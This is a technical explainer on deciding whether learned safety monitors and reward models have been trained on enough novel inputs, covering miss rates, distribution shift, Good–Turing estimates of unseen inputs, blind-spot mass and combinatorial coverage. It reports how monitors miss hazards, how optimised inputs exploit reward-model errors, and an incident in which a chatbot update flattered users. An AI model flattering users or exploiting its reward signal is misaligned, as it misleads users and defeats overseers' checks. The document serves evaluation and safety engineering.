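# How to tell whether a learned safety monitor or reward model has seen enough novel inputs to be trusted

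## What "seen enough" means for a monitor or reward model

A learned monitor is a model trained to flag dangerous inputs, outputs or internal states in another system. A reward model is trained to score behaviour. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons, then use its scores to train another system or choose among that system's outputs. Both models learn from a finite sample and then run on inputs nobody checked in advance, so anyone who relies on them has to decide whether the sample was good enough.

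Whether a monitor or reward model has seen enough depends on how its sample relates to the inputs it will receive and how often it errs on those inputs, not on sample size alone. A thousand frames with people in them are more useful to a person detector than a million frames of an empty aisle.

### A warehouse camera and a chatbot

Suppose a robot carries goods along aisles that people also use. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) lists slowing down, stopping and making a detour as the options for such a robot when someone enters its path. A learned monitor gives each camera frame a score between 0 and 1, and the robot stops if the score exceeds a set threshold.

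In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) tested a similar set-up. They ran a standard person detector on public video of pedestrians, placed simulated stationary robots in the scenes, and checked whether a stop rule fired when a person came too close. The detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another, and these misses were the largest source of missed danger. A plausible reason is that the cameras looked down from a height, while the detector had learned from mostly everyday photographs. On six frames from a camera almost directly overhead, it found only 9% of the pedestrians.

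The other example is a reward model for a chatbot. Human raters see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. In the usual form (the Bradley–Terry model), which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, the scores r(A) and r(B) translate into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

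Only the gap between the scores affects the predicted preference. If A scores 1 point higher, that corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater prefers A, and a 3-point lead corresponds to 95%. The reward model is wrong when it gives the worse answer the higher score. The chatbot is the policy in this example. In general, the policy is the system whose behaviour a reward model scores or a monitor watches.

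### Counting the errors

A monitor can go wrong by missing a hazard (a false negative) or by raising an alarm without one (a false positive). Here are invented counts for 10,000 frames from the warehouse:

| | Person in the path | Path clear |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 true positives | 198 false positives |
| No alarm | 10 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives |

The monitor misses 10 of 100 hazards, so its false negative rate, or miss rate, is 10% and its detection rate is 90%. It raises false alarms on 198 of 9,900 clear frames, a false positive rate of 2%. Its accuracy, the share of all frames it classes correctly, is 97.9%, lower than the 99% that a monitor would reach by never raising an alarm.

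A monitor that misses less usually raises more false alarms. In the scene where the detector found 43% of people, Taiwo and Ekechi compared a rule that used the full ground distance between person and robot with one that ignored depth. The full-distance rule missed 56.7% of unsafe moments, and 64.5% of its stops were justified. The rule that ignored depth missed 38.8%, but only 17.4% of its stops were justified.

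Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three hazard frames score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and three clear frames score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the hazard frame scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC doesn't reflect how common hazards are, and it can be high even when the detection rate at the threshold in use is poor. Its meaning also depends on what counts as positive, which is a hazard for a hazard monitor but an unfamiliar input for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.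 They then tried to flag dogs as unfamiliar by their distance from the training data in the network's internal features, and the AUROC was 0.537.

### Why a good score on held-out data is not enough

Developers normally hold out a random part of their data, train on the rest and report accuracy on the held-out part. The result estimates the error rate on the distribution that produced the data. Even a very good estimate can leave open whether the monitor or reward model should be trusted.

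Suppose people squatting to reach a low shelf appear in one frame in 2,000. A random test set of 10,000 frames would contain about five such frames, and a monitor that missed all five would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. In the table above, those five frames could be half of all the misses, but the four counts wouldn't show it. Testers who worry about such cases choose a way to divide inputs into kinds, such as "pedestrian, night, rain", and test each kind. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes camera tests with a five-year-old child standing and squatting, a hiking pole, and the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera missed the grill leg in a park-cleaning trial.

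Averages hide weak spots in reward models too. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1 across six domains. It scored 96.7 on safety and 66.3 on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter "u".

A random split can also overstate how well a model performs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find runways in landing images. They split the data by runway, because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split would put near copies in both the training and test sets. The problem is worse with warehouse video, where consecutive frames barely differ. Quirks shared across a dataset are harder to spot. In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, every correct maths answer appeared in a typeset box and every wrong one under a heading.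 When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, ranking accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, a weakness that more test items with the same quirk would not have exposed.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for inferring deployed behaviour from a test: enough samples, test inputs distributed like those in deployment, and success that extends beyond the particular test items. Enlarging a random held-out set helps mainly with the first condition.

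Re-weighting test results can correct part of a known mismatch between test and operating conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting results by how often each class of condition should occur in operation. Suppose the warehouse monitor errs on 10% of night frames and 1% of day frames. If night frames make up 5% of the test set but 40% of real operation, the measured error rate is 1.45%, while the rate in operation is 4.6%. Re-weighting needs at least some test items from each class, because an untested class has no measured error rate to weight.

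OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example of such a gap. An April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had probably contributed to the problem.

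### The target: a bound on errors in operation

The quantity that matters is an error rate over the operating distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs actually reach the model in use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · [1 if the response to x is wrong, 0 otherwise]

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same quantity, which they call the "probability of misclassification per random input". For a monitor, the important part is the miss rate, which is the probability that it raises no alarm when there is a hazard. A claim of trust then has the form "with 99% confidence, the miss rate in operation is below 1%", together with some limit on false alarms.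 For a reward model, the analogous figure is the probability that it ranks the worse of two answers higher, over the pairs it will be given in use.

The acceptable error rate has to be derived from the surrounding system. Pai gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It checks twelve images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. If the images are treated as independent trials, the maximum miss rate under the binomial formula is 12.4% per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. Measuring the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, takes 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution.

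Both assumptions matter a great deal. If the system misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, it overlooks about 1 sign in 20,000. If glare spoils all twelve images of a sign together, the same per-image rate means it overlooks 1 sign in 10.

### Four ways an input can be new

"Novel" covers several situations that call for different evidence.

| How the input is new | Warehouse camera | Chatbot reward model |
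|---|---|---|
| Rare, but from the same distribution | A worker lying on the floor to read a label | A question on an obscure point of medieval law |
| Changed in appearance, same correct label | The same aisle through a fogged lens | The same two answers with odd spacing |
| A new kind altogether | The first child on a site where only adults had worked | The first answers in the form of long computer programs |
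| Produced by an optimiser or adversary | A jacket with a pattern designed to defeat the detector | An answer that training has shaped to score highly |

Rare inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so more data from the same source would eventually include them, and a test for a changed distribution should not fire. Strictly, they are not out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution. In practice, rare inputs are hard to distinguish from new ones. If a finite sample contains no children, for example, it cannot show whether the probability of a child is zero or one in a million.

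A change of appearance, which the literature calls covariate shift, doesn't change the correct answer, so a robust model can still get it right. A new kind of object can be worse. As Li and colleagues point out, a classifier that knows only cats and dogs has no correct label to give an aeroplane. The warehouse monitor avoids this problem because either "stop" or "proceed" is right for any frame. The term "semantic shift" has more than one meaning in this literature. Li and colleagues use it for new classes, whereas Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, use it for familiar classes with new attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained in summer.

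Optimised inputs differ from all of these because the search that produces them can converge on the model's mistakes. An error too rare to matter much among random answers, say one in a million, matters a great deal if training pushes a policy towards it. This can happen even when the prompts stay the same. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes a shift in prompts from a shift in responses, which can follow from an update to the chatbot.

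### Before deployment and at run time

Before deployment, the question is how much of the whole operating distribution the training data represent poorly. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask, among other things, whether a data set is relevant (German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads) and complete (it contains the right combinations of features). In a check of this kind, Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 runway training images with the operating conditions they had written down and found that only about 64% of the images fell within them.

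At run time, engineers need to know whether a single frame belongs to the poorly represented part of the distribution. They cannot infer this from an answer about the whole distribution, so they use a novelty score, a number meant to indicate how unlike the training data a single input is. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) considers a definition under which a set of images is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous, but it cannot be used to classify an individual image.

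The earlier question still matters even with a good run-time test. Suppose 2% of warehouse frames are poorly represented in the training data. Without a run-time test, the robot acts on those frames at an unknown error rate. With a perfect test, it stops for all of them. At ten frames a second, that means a stop every five seconds if those frames are evenly spaced.

### Novelty and error come apart

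A model can be right about an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues brightened standard test images until a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13 points, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded at least four correct answers for each wrong one. Reward models can also work on inputs unlike their training data. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average on a multilingual benchmark than models trained in the target languages.

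Errors also occur on familiar inputs. The network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. In most of their tests with new classes, even a perfect novelty detector would have missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, because those mistakes were on familiar inputs.

Poor representation is best treated as missing evidence, because the error rate on those inputs is unknown and may be low. Even when inputs are well represented, the error rate on them still has to be measured.

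### The word "coverage"

Safety engineers often use "coverage" for what this report calls the detection rate. For classifiers that may decline to answer, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of inputs that get a prediction. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a coverage of 84.82% because a classifier answered 8,482 of 10,000 test images and deferred on the rest. The figure does not measure what the training data contained. Taiwo and Ekechi use the word for the share of pedestrian positions for which their system produced an estimate. In reinforcement-learning theory, the coverage coefficient measures how well the policy that generated the data represents another policy's outputs, and a large value means poor representation.

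Here, "coverage" means data coverage, or how much of the operating distribution the training data adequately represent. This definition leaves open what counts as one kind of input and how many examples of each kind are enough.

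## Estimating how much of the input stream is still unseen

Suppose engineers have divided inputs into kinds and logged a sample from operation. They want to estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next input is of a kind that never occurred in the sample. They can't use each kind's share of the sample as its probability, because any kind that never occurred would get a probability of zero. The estimate of the unseen mass would then always be zero, as Feldman, Kale and colleagues point out in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026).

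The standard solution is the Good–Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* credits it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

### Kinds that occur exactly once

If f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a sample of n inputs, the estimate is:

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

We can see why by removing one scene from the log and checking whether its kind occurs in the rest. If it doesn't, its kind would have been new had the scene arrived last. This happens exactly when the kind occurs once in the full log, so repeating the check for every scene and taking the share whose kind would have been new gives f₁/n.

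The same reasoning works in symbols. For a kind with probability p, the chance that a given scene is of that kind and that none of the other n − 1 scenes is equals p(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁/n:

E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The sum on the right is also the expected unseen mass after n − 1 scenes, because a kind with probability p is still unseen with probability (1 − p)^(n−1) and then contributes p to the unseen mass. The estimate is therefore unbiased for a sample of n − 1 scenes. For the full sample of n scenes, its bias is at most 1/n, regardless of the number of kinds or their probabilities.

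The error in any one log can be larger. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that, for large samples, the Good-Turing estimator's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. It also shows that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n, which limits the room for improvement.

If 180 kinds of scene occur exactly once in a log of 10,000 warehouse scenes, the estimated unseen mass is 180/10,000, or 1.8%. The worst-case root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.6179/10,000, or about 0.8 percentage points.

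Most logs should do better than the worst case, which is close to what happens with about 11,700 equally likely kinds. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula for the expected squared error that uses f₂, the number of kinds that occur exactly twice:

squared error ≈ (1/n) · [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

If 70 kinds occur twice in the warehouse log, the typical error is about 0.2 points.

A safety claim needs a bound as well as a typical error. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the worst-case figure, gives at most a 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than about 3.5 percentage points. The engineers could then claim, with 95% confidence, that the unseen mass is below roughly 5.3%. An older bound that Rajaraman and colleagues quote is too loose to be useful at this sample size, because it allows an error of 79 percentage points.

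The estimator is least informative when the unseen mass is very small. For a worst-case error of 0.01 points, the engineers would need about 62 million scenes. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can guarantee a small *relative* error for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though one unseen mass is 7/5 of the other. Good–Turing achieves a small relative error for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare kinds together carry a lot of probability. But if no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, though the true value could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

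### The same scenes, divided more finely

The figure of 180 depends on how the engineers divided the scenes into kinds. Suppose they first used lighting, floor condition and the posture of any person in view, then added the aisle, the colour of the person's clothing and the type of any vehicle nearby. The log still has 10,000 scenes, but 2,400 kinds now occur exactly once, so the estimated unseen mass is 24%.

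The images and the monitor are the same as before, but the new division into kinds has moved the estimate by 22 points. The worst-case error is still about 0.8 points because it depends only on n. Splitting kinds can never lower the estimate, since a scene that was the only one of its kind remains the only one. The estimate is 0% if all scenes count as one kind and 100%, or very close, if every distinct image counts as its own kind. An estimate of unseen mass therefore means little without a description of the kinds used.

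Instead of sorting scenes into fixed kinds, engineers can choose a rule for when one scene is close enough to another, then count the logged scenes that have no close neighbour elsewhere in the log. If 300 of the 10,000 scenes have none, the estimated unseen share of the input stream is 3%. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for any such rule, the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of logged scenes. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proved a related result for the inputs close to values seen exactly k times, showing that overlap between neighbourhoods doesn't worsen the order of the error.

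Both results hold only if the rule is fixed in advance, so engineers can't tune the distance on the same log until the answer looks good. The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of kinds did, because a stricter rule leaves more scenes without neighbours.

### A stopping rule from software testing

Software testers already use the estimator to decide when to stop. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats fuzzing as a wildlife survey in which each input is a captured animal and each path through the program's code is a species.

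His main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | about 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

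Böhme suggests continuing the test after 12 hours and probably stopping after 24. The time since the last new path, which AFL normally displays, would have suggested the opposite. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 of the estimated 5,408 paths it could reach, and nothing had crashed.

The estimate also puts an upper limit on the risk of failure. If no input has crashed the program so far, a crash would be something new, so it can't be more likely than discovering something new. Böhme covers crashes on familiar paths by counting "this path, with a crash" as a separate species. Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the guarantee covers only failures that the testing tools can recognise. This is a bigger obstacle for a warehouse monitor, because a tool can detect many memory errors automatically, but someone has to label a frame before anyone knows that the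 monitor missed a child in it. Without labels, the estimate covers only the chance of meeting a new kind of scene, and the monitor may still miss people in familiar ones.

The same paper gives a formula for how the estimate should fall as the sample grows. It first estimates the number of kinds still missing as f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂). After m more inputs, the unseen mass should be about:

(f₁/n) · [n·f₀ / (n·f₀ + f₁)]^(m+1)

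With 180 kinds seen once and 70 seen twice, f₀ is about 231, and the engineers would need roughly 8,900 more scenes to halve the unseen mass to 0.9%. Reaching 0.1% would take about 37,000 more scenes in total, but that forecast is less reliable, since ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

One camera scene can have several new features at once. If engineers log tags such as "forklift", "child" and "wet floor" and count each tag as a kind, a single strange scene might add five tags that occur in no other scene. Dividing the number of tags that occur in only one scene by n then estimates the expected number of new tags in the next scene, which can exceed 1 and isn't a probability.

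*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth test run enters a rarely visited part of a program. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21. The paper's remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this correction cut the median error to a fifth of its previous size, and a tester following it would have wasted about a seventh as much time before stopping. The equivalent for the warehouse is to count scenes that contain a tag found in no other scene.

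Fuzzers also tend to steer towards inputs that have led to discoveries, so the probability of finding a specific error rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Engineers who look for unusual warehouse scenes change their sampling probabilities in a similar way. The scenes they find may be excellent training data, but they don't belong in the log used for the estimate.

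### Blind-spot mass

One example of a kind may not be enough for a model to learn from. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of examples, τ, and define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all kinds that fall short of it:

B(τ) = Σ P(x) · [1 if kind x occurs fewer than τ times, 0 otherwise]

With τ = 1, this is the unseen mass. For larger thresholds, Good–Turing has a natural extension. Feldman and colleagues give the estimate for the total probability of kinds that occur exactly k times as (k + 1)·f₍k+1₎/n, where f₍k+1₎ is the number of kinds that occur k + 1 times. Adding these up for k = 0 to 4 gives an estimate for τ = 5:

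B(5) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄ + 5f₅) / n

The blind-spot mass is the share of the sample that belongs to kinds with five examples or fewer. Suppose that in the warehouse log, 180 kinds of scene occur once, 70 twice, 45 three times, 30 four times and 25 five times. Those kinds account for 700 scenes, so the blind-spot mass is about 7%.

Pal and colleagues also define a risk-weighted version, which multiplies each kind's probability by a weight w(x) for how serious an error on that kind would be. In their illustration with wearable motion sensors, τ is 150. Walking has 307 examples, which is above τ, so it contributes nothing. Falling forwards has 122 examples, 7.3% of the data, and a weight of 1, so it contributes 0.073. Climbing stairs has 134 examples and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.048.

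The leave-one-out argument also works when kinds are weighted, and it doesn't require weights for kinds that nobody has seen. For τ = 1, the estimate is the sum of the weights of the kinds that occur once, divided by n. Suppose the engineers give scenes with a person in the robot's path a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. If 40 of the 180 kinds that occur once have a person in the path, the weighted estimate is 0.4%.

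Scenes with a person in the path are rare, so their unseen mass can be much higher than the overall figure of 1.8%. If only 100 of the 10,000 scenes have a person in the path, 40 of those 100 are the only ones of their kind. Good–Turing applied to these 100 scenes alone then gives an unseen mass of 40%, with a worst-case error of about 8 points.

To connect blind-spot mass to performance, Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts:

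accuracy = (1 − B) · (accuracy on well-represented kinds) + B · (accuracy on the rest)

If the blind-spot mass B is 7%, and the model is 99% accurate on well-represented inputs and 60% accurate on under-represented ones, its overall accuracy is 96.3%. They call this a ceiling imposed by coverage, but the equation holds for any division of the inputs into two groups. It implies a limit on accuracy only if there is evidence that the model does badly on under-represented inputs. With a blind-spot mass of 95%, a model that gets 90% of those inputs right and all the others right would be about 90% accurate overall.

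### Does 95% of real use fall into blind spots?

The main result in *Blind-Spot Mass* is that 94.9% of the probability belongs to kinds of input with fewer than five examples, in both wearable-sensor data and hospital admissions. The data don't support Pal and colleagues' conclusion that the match between two such different fields is evidence of a general property of machine learning in deployment.

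The hospital data come from a public demonstration set with 275 admissions, and each admission's kind is the first four digits of its main diagnosis code. A diagnosis would have to account for about 1.8% of admissions to be expected five times in 275, and few are that common. The reported share corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions, so the other 14 belong to at most two diagnoses that reached the threshold. A larger extract from the same hospital could give a much lower figure even if its patients had not changed.

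For the wearable sensors, the result depends on how the recordings are divided into kinds. The data set has 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. If each activity counts as one kind, the five activities listed in the paper have between 122 and 307 recordings each, far above a threshold of five. The 94.9% figure comes from a much finer division by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, meant to imitate the variety of everyday use.

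The paper shows this effect on a second sensor data set, which has 1,533 overlapping recordings from two people. Adding tilt and then intensity raised the number of kinds from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. Since finer kinds can push the blind-spot mass towards 100% and coarser ones towards 0%, the match with the hospital data is weak evidence of a general pattern.

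The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but its reported results use each kind's share of the sample as its probability. This gives unseen kinds zero probability, so the result at τ = 1 would always be zero. In the warehouse example, using sample shares gives 5.75% at τ = 5, while Good–Turing gives 7%.

The shortcut lowers the reported figure, so it doesn't explain why the figure is so high. The small sample and the fine division affect it far more. In the hospital data, the Good–Turing figure would be between 94.9% and 96.7%. The definition of blind-spot mass is still useful, but 95% shouldn't serve as a rule of thumb for other systems.

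### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

Good–Turing can also distinguish situations that have the same failure count. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at NASA, Koopman (2018) imagines a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. There could be 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, or 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In both cases, developers test the car for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

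If surprises arrive at random, the expected results are:

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different types found | 100 | 995 |
| Types found exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is a new type | 0.005% | 99% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

Both cars have the same record of 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the first case, testing finds each type of surprise about ten times, and the fixes remove nearly all the danger. In the second, testing finds only 1% of the types, and fixing them improves the car by about 1%. Developers can tell the two cases apart by counting the types found exactly once. That count also gives the failure rate after the fixes. In the second case it is 990 per billion miles, or one new type of surprise every 1.01 million miles.

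They wouldn't need the full billion miles to find out. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. About 37 types would have occurred exactly once in the first world, and nearly 100 in the second. After 10 million miles, however, the expected counts would be about 9 and 10, too close to tell apart. (The mileage needed to demonstrate a given failure rate is a separate calculation.)

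The two worlds are hypothetical, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his next slide. He is more definite in his later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he argues that developers of self-driving cars have come to realise there are too many edge cases to catch them all.

He also doubts that retraining always fixes a problem once developers have found it, but the example assumes it does. The example also assumes that developers know when two surprises are of the same type. If one fix removes a thousand of the 100,000 types, those types should count as one here, and the second world is less hopeless than it looks.

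### What the estimate assumes

Good–Turing assumes that the inputs in the sample are independent, but video frames aren't. At ten frames a second, a worker who lies on the floor for five seconds appears in 50 consecutive frames, so even a very rare event won't be counted as a kind that occurs once.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that the Good-Turing estimate can be badly wrong when a sequence usually repeats its last value. Suppose there are a million equally likely kinds of scene, and each new frame has a 1% chance of switching to a randomly chosen kind. In 10,000 frames, the camera records about 100 kinds, so the unseen mass is about 99.99%. But a kind appears in exactly one frame only if the scene switches twice in a row, which should happen about once in the recording. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore about one frame in 10,000, or 0.01%.

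Their solution is to leave out a window of neighbouring frames along with the frame under test, then check whether the remaining frames include one of the same kind. The window must be long enough for the scene to change. The squared error is then roughly proportional to the time the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, divided by the number of frames. A long recording of slowly changing scenes therefore gives a much less accurate estimate than the same number of independent frames would. Engineers can also log one frame per scene, with enough time between scenes, though scenes from a busy week at one site may still resemble each other.

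The sample must also come from the operating distribution. Böhme says the same of fuzzing, where the estimate applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A log from a warehouse with only adult staff can't be used to estimate the unseen mass for a shop where children run about. For a reward model, a log of prompts and answers may no longer meet this condition after developers update the chatbot.

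Training data often don't represent the operating stream, because developers collected them elsewhere or deliberately added rare cases. If engineers have a fresh log from operation, they can use a simpler method and count how many of its scenes belong to kinds missing from the training data. If 300 of 10,000 independent scenes do, the missing share is about 3%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Good–Turing is mainly useful when there is no fresh sample, and engineers must use the same data both to identify the known kinds and to estimate the missing share.

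Using the estimate to judge a monitor assumes that the monitor behaves the same way on all inputs of the same kind. Koopman describes two street scenes that show how this can fail. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should drive on once the pedestrian has let go and crossed. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. If inputs were grouped by the objects present, both scenes would count as the same kind, so a log full of the first would make the second look well represented.

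Engineers can check this assumption only for attributes they have labelled. For example, they can split a well-represented kind, such as "person, night, dry floor", by posture. If the monitor misses 2% of people standing and 30% of people squatting, they need to include posture when defining kinds and estimate the unseen mass again. If it misses 2% of both, the extra split would only inflate the estimate.

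## Measuring coverage by attributes and by network activations

An estimate of unseen mass depends on how engineers divide inputs into kinds, which they usually do with a list of attributes. They describe the intended operating conditions by attributes such as lighting, floor condition and type of object, give each a few possible values, and check which values and combinations occur in the data. They can then collect scenes with the missing ones.

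### Counting combinations

Suppose the warehouse engineers choose 20 attributes with five values each. Their data could contain all 100 values and still have no child in dim light, so they also count combinations:

| What the data should contain | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 20 × 5 | 100 |
| Every pair of values | 190 × 25 | 4,750 |
| Every triple of values | 1,140 × 125 | 142,500 |
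| Every full combination | 5²⁰ | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of values. Collecting every combination of all 20 attributes is impossible in practice, because a camera that recorded a new one in every frame, at ten frames a second, would need about 300,000 years.

Engineers therefore pick a small number t and measure t-way combinatorial coverage, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as:

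t-way coverage = (t-way combinations in the data) / (all valid t-way combinations)

Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as bright sunlight at midnight. If the data contain 4,500 of the 4,750 pairs, pairwise coverage (t = 2) is about 95%.

The case for a small t comes from ordinary software. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites evidence that nearly all software failures come from interactions between a few parameters. This may not hold for image classifiers, since their output depends on thousands of pixels at once.

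A dataset can reach 100% pairwise coverage and still be too small to train a monitor anyone would trust. Each frame contains 190 pairs, and a carefully chosen set of 50 frames can contain all 4,750. Those 50 frames would contain at most 40% of the triples. If the monitor fails only when someone squats in dim light on a wet floor, the data could include every pair of those conditions but never all three together.

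A single image is also enough to count a combination as covered, as Sahu and Carlan (2024) note in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. Engineers can instead require a minimum number of examples, like the threshold τ in blind-spot mass. But even one example is hard to get when values are rare. If 1% of scenes are foggy and 1% independently include a child, a log of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing no child in fog.

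A large data set can also leave most combinations of attribute values empty. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. They divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, giving 192,000 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data fell into only 6,455 cells, or 3.4%. They then removed cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or could not get dangerously close in time. Coverage dropped to 2.6%, because more than two-thirds of the occupied cells were among those removed.

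Nobody had designed the simulations to fill the cells, so a low figure was to be expected. The cells also omit the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in these simulations. Even a score of 100% would therefore be no evidence about an aircraft that climbs or descends.

### Comparing training data with operation

Engineers who compare an operation log with the training data can count missing combinations as well as missing kinds of scene. Set-difference combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another:

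missing share = (combinations in operation but not in training) / (combinations in operation)

If the warehouse log contains 3,000 pairs and 240 of them never occur in training, the missing share is 8%. A high value is bad. The share doesn't measure how many frames are affected, because a pair that occurs in one frame counts as much as a pair that occurs in half of them.

In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues use the measure to explain an odd result with satellite images of aircraft. A model trained on 21,151 images lost accuracy on a second set of 10,849, but a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. They argue that one could have predicted this from the missing combinations. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result and concerns only one pair of data sets.

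### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires data sets that approximate the real world well, but according to Sahu and Carlan it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. Ashmore and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance refers to proportions within the data set, such as the number of examples per class, and accuracy includes correct labels. They set no numerical threshold for any of the four properties, so developers can't learn from them what percentage of coverage is enough.

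A newer automotive document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a chapter on data sets, from safety analysis and requirements to validation and maintenance. It covers metrics and thresholds in its chapter on deriving safety requirements, which suggests that developers work out thresholds for their own systems.

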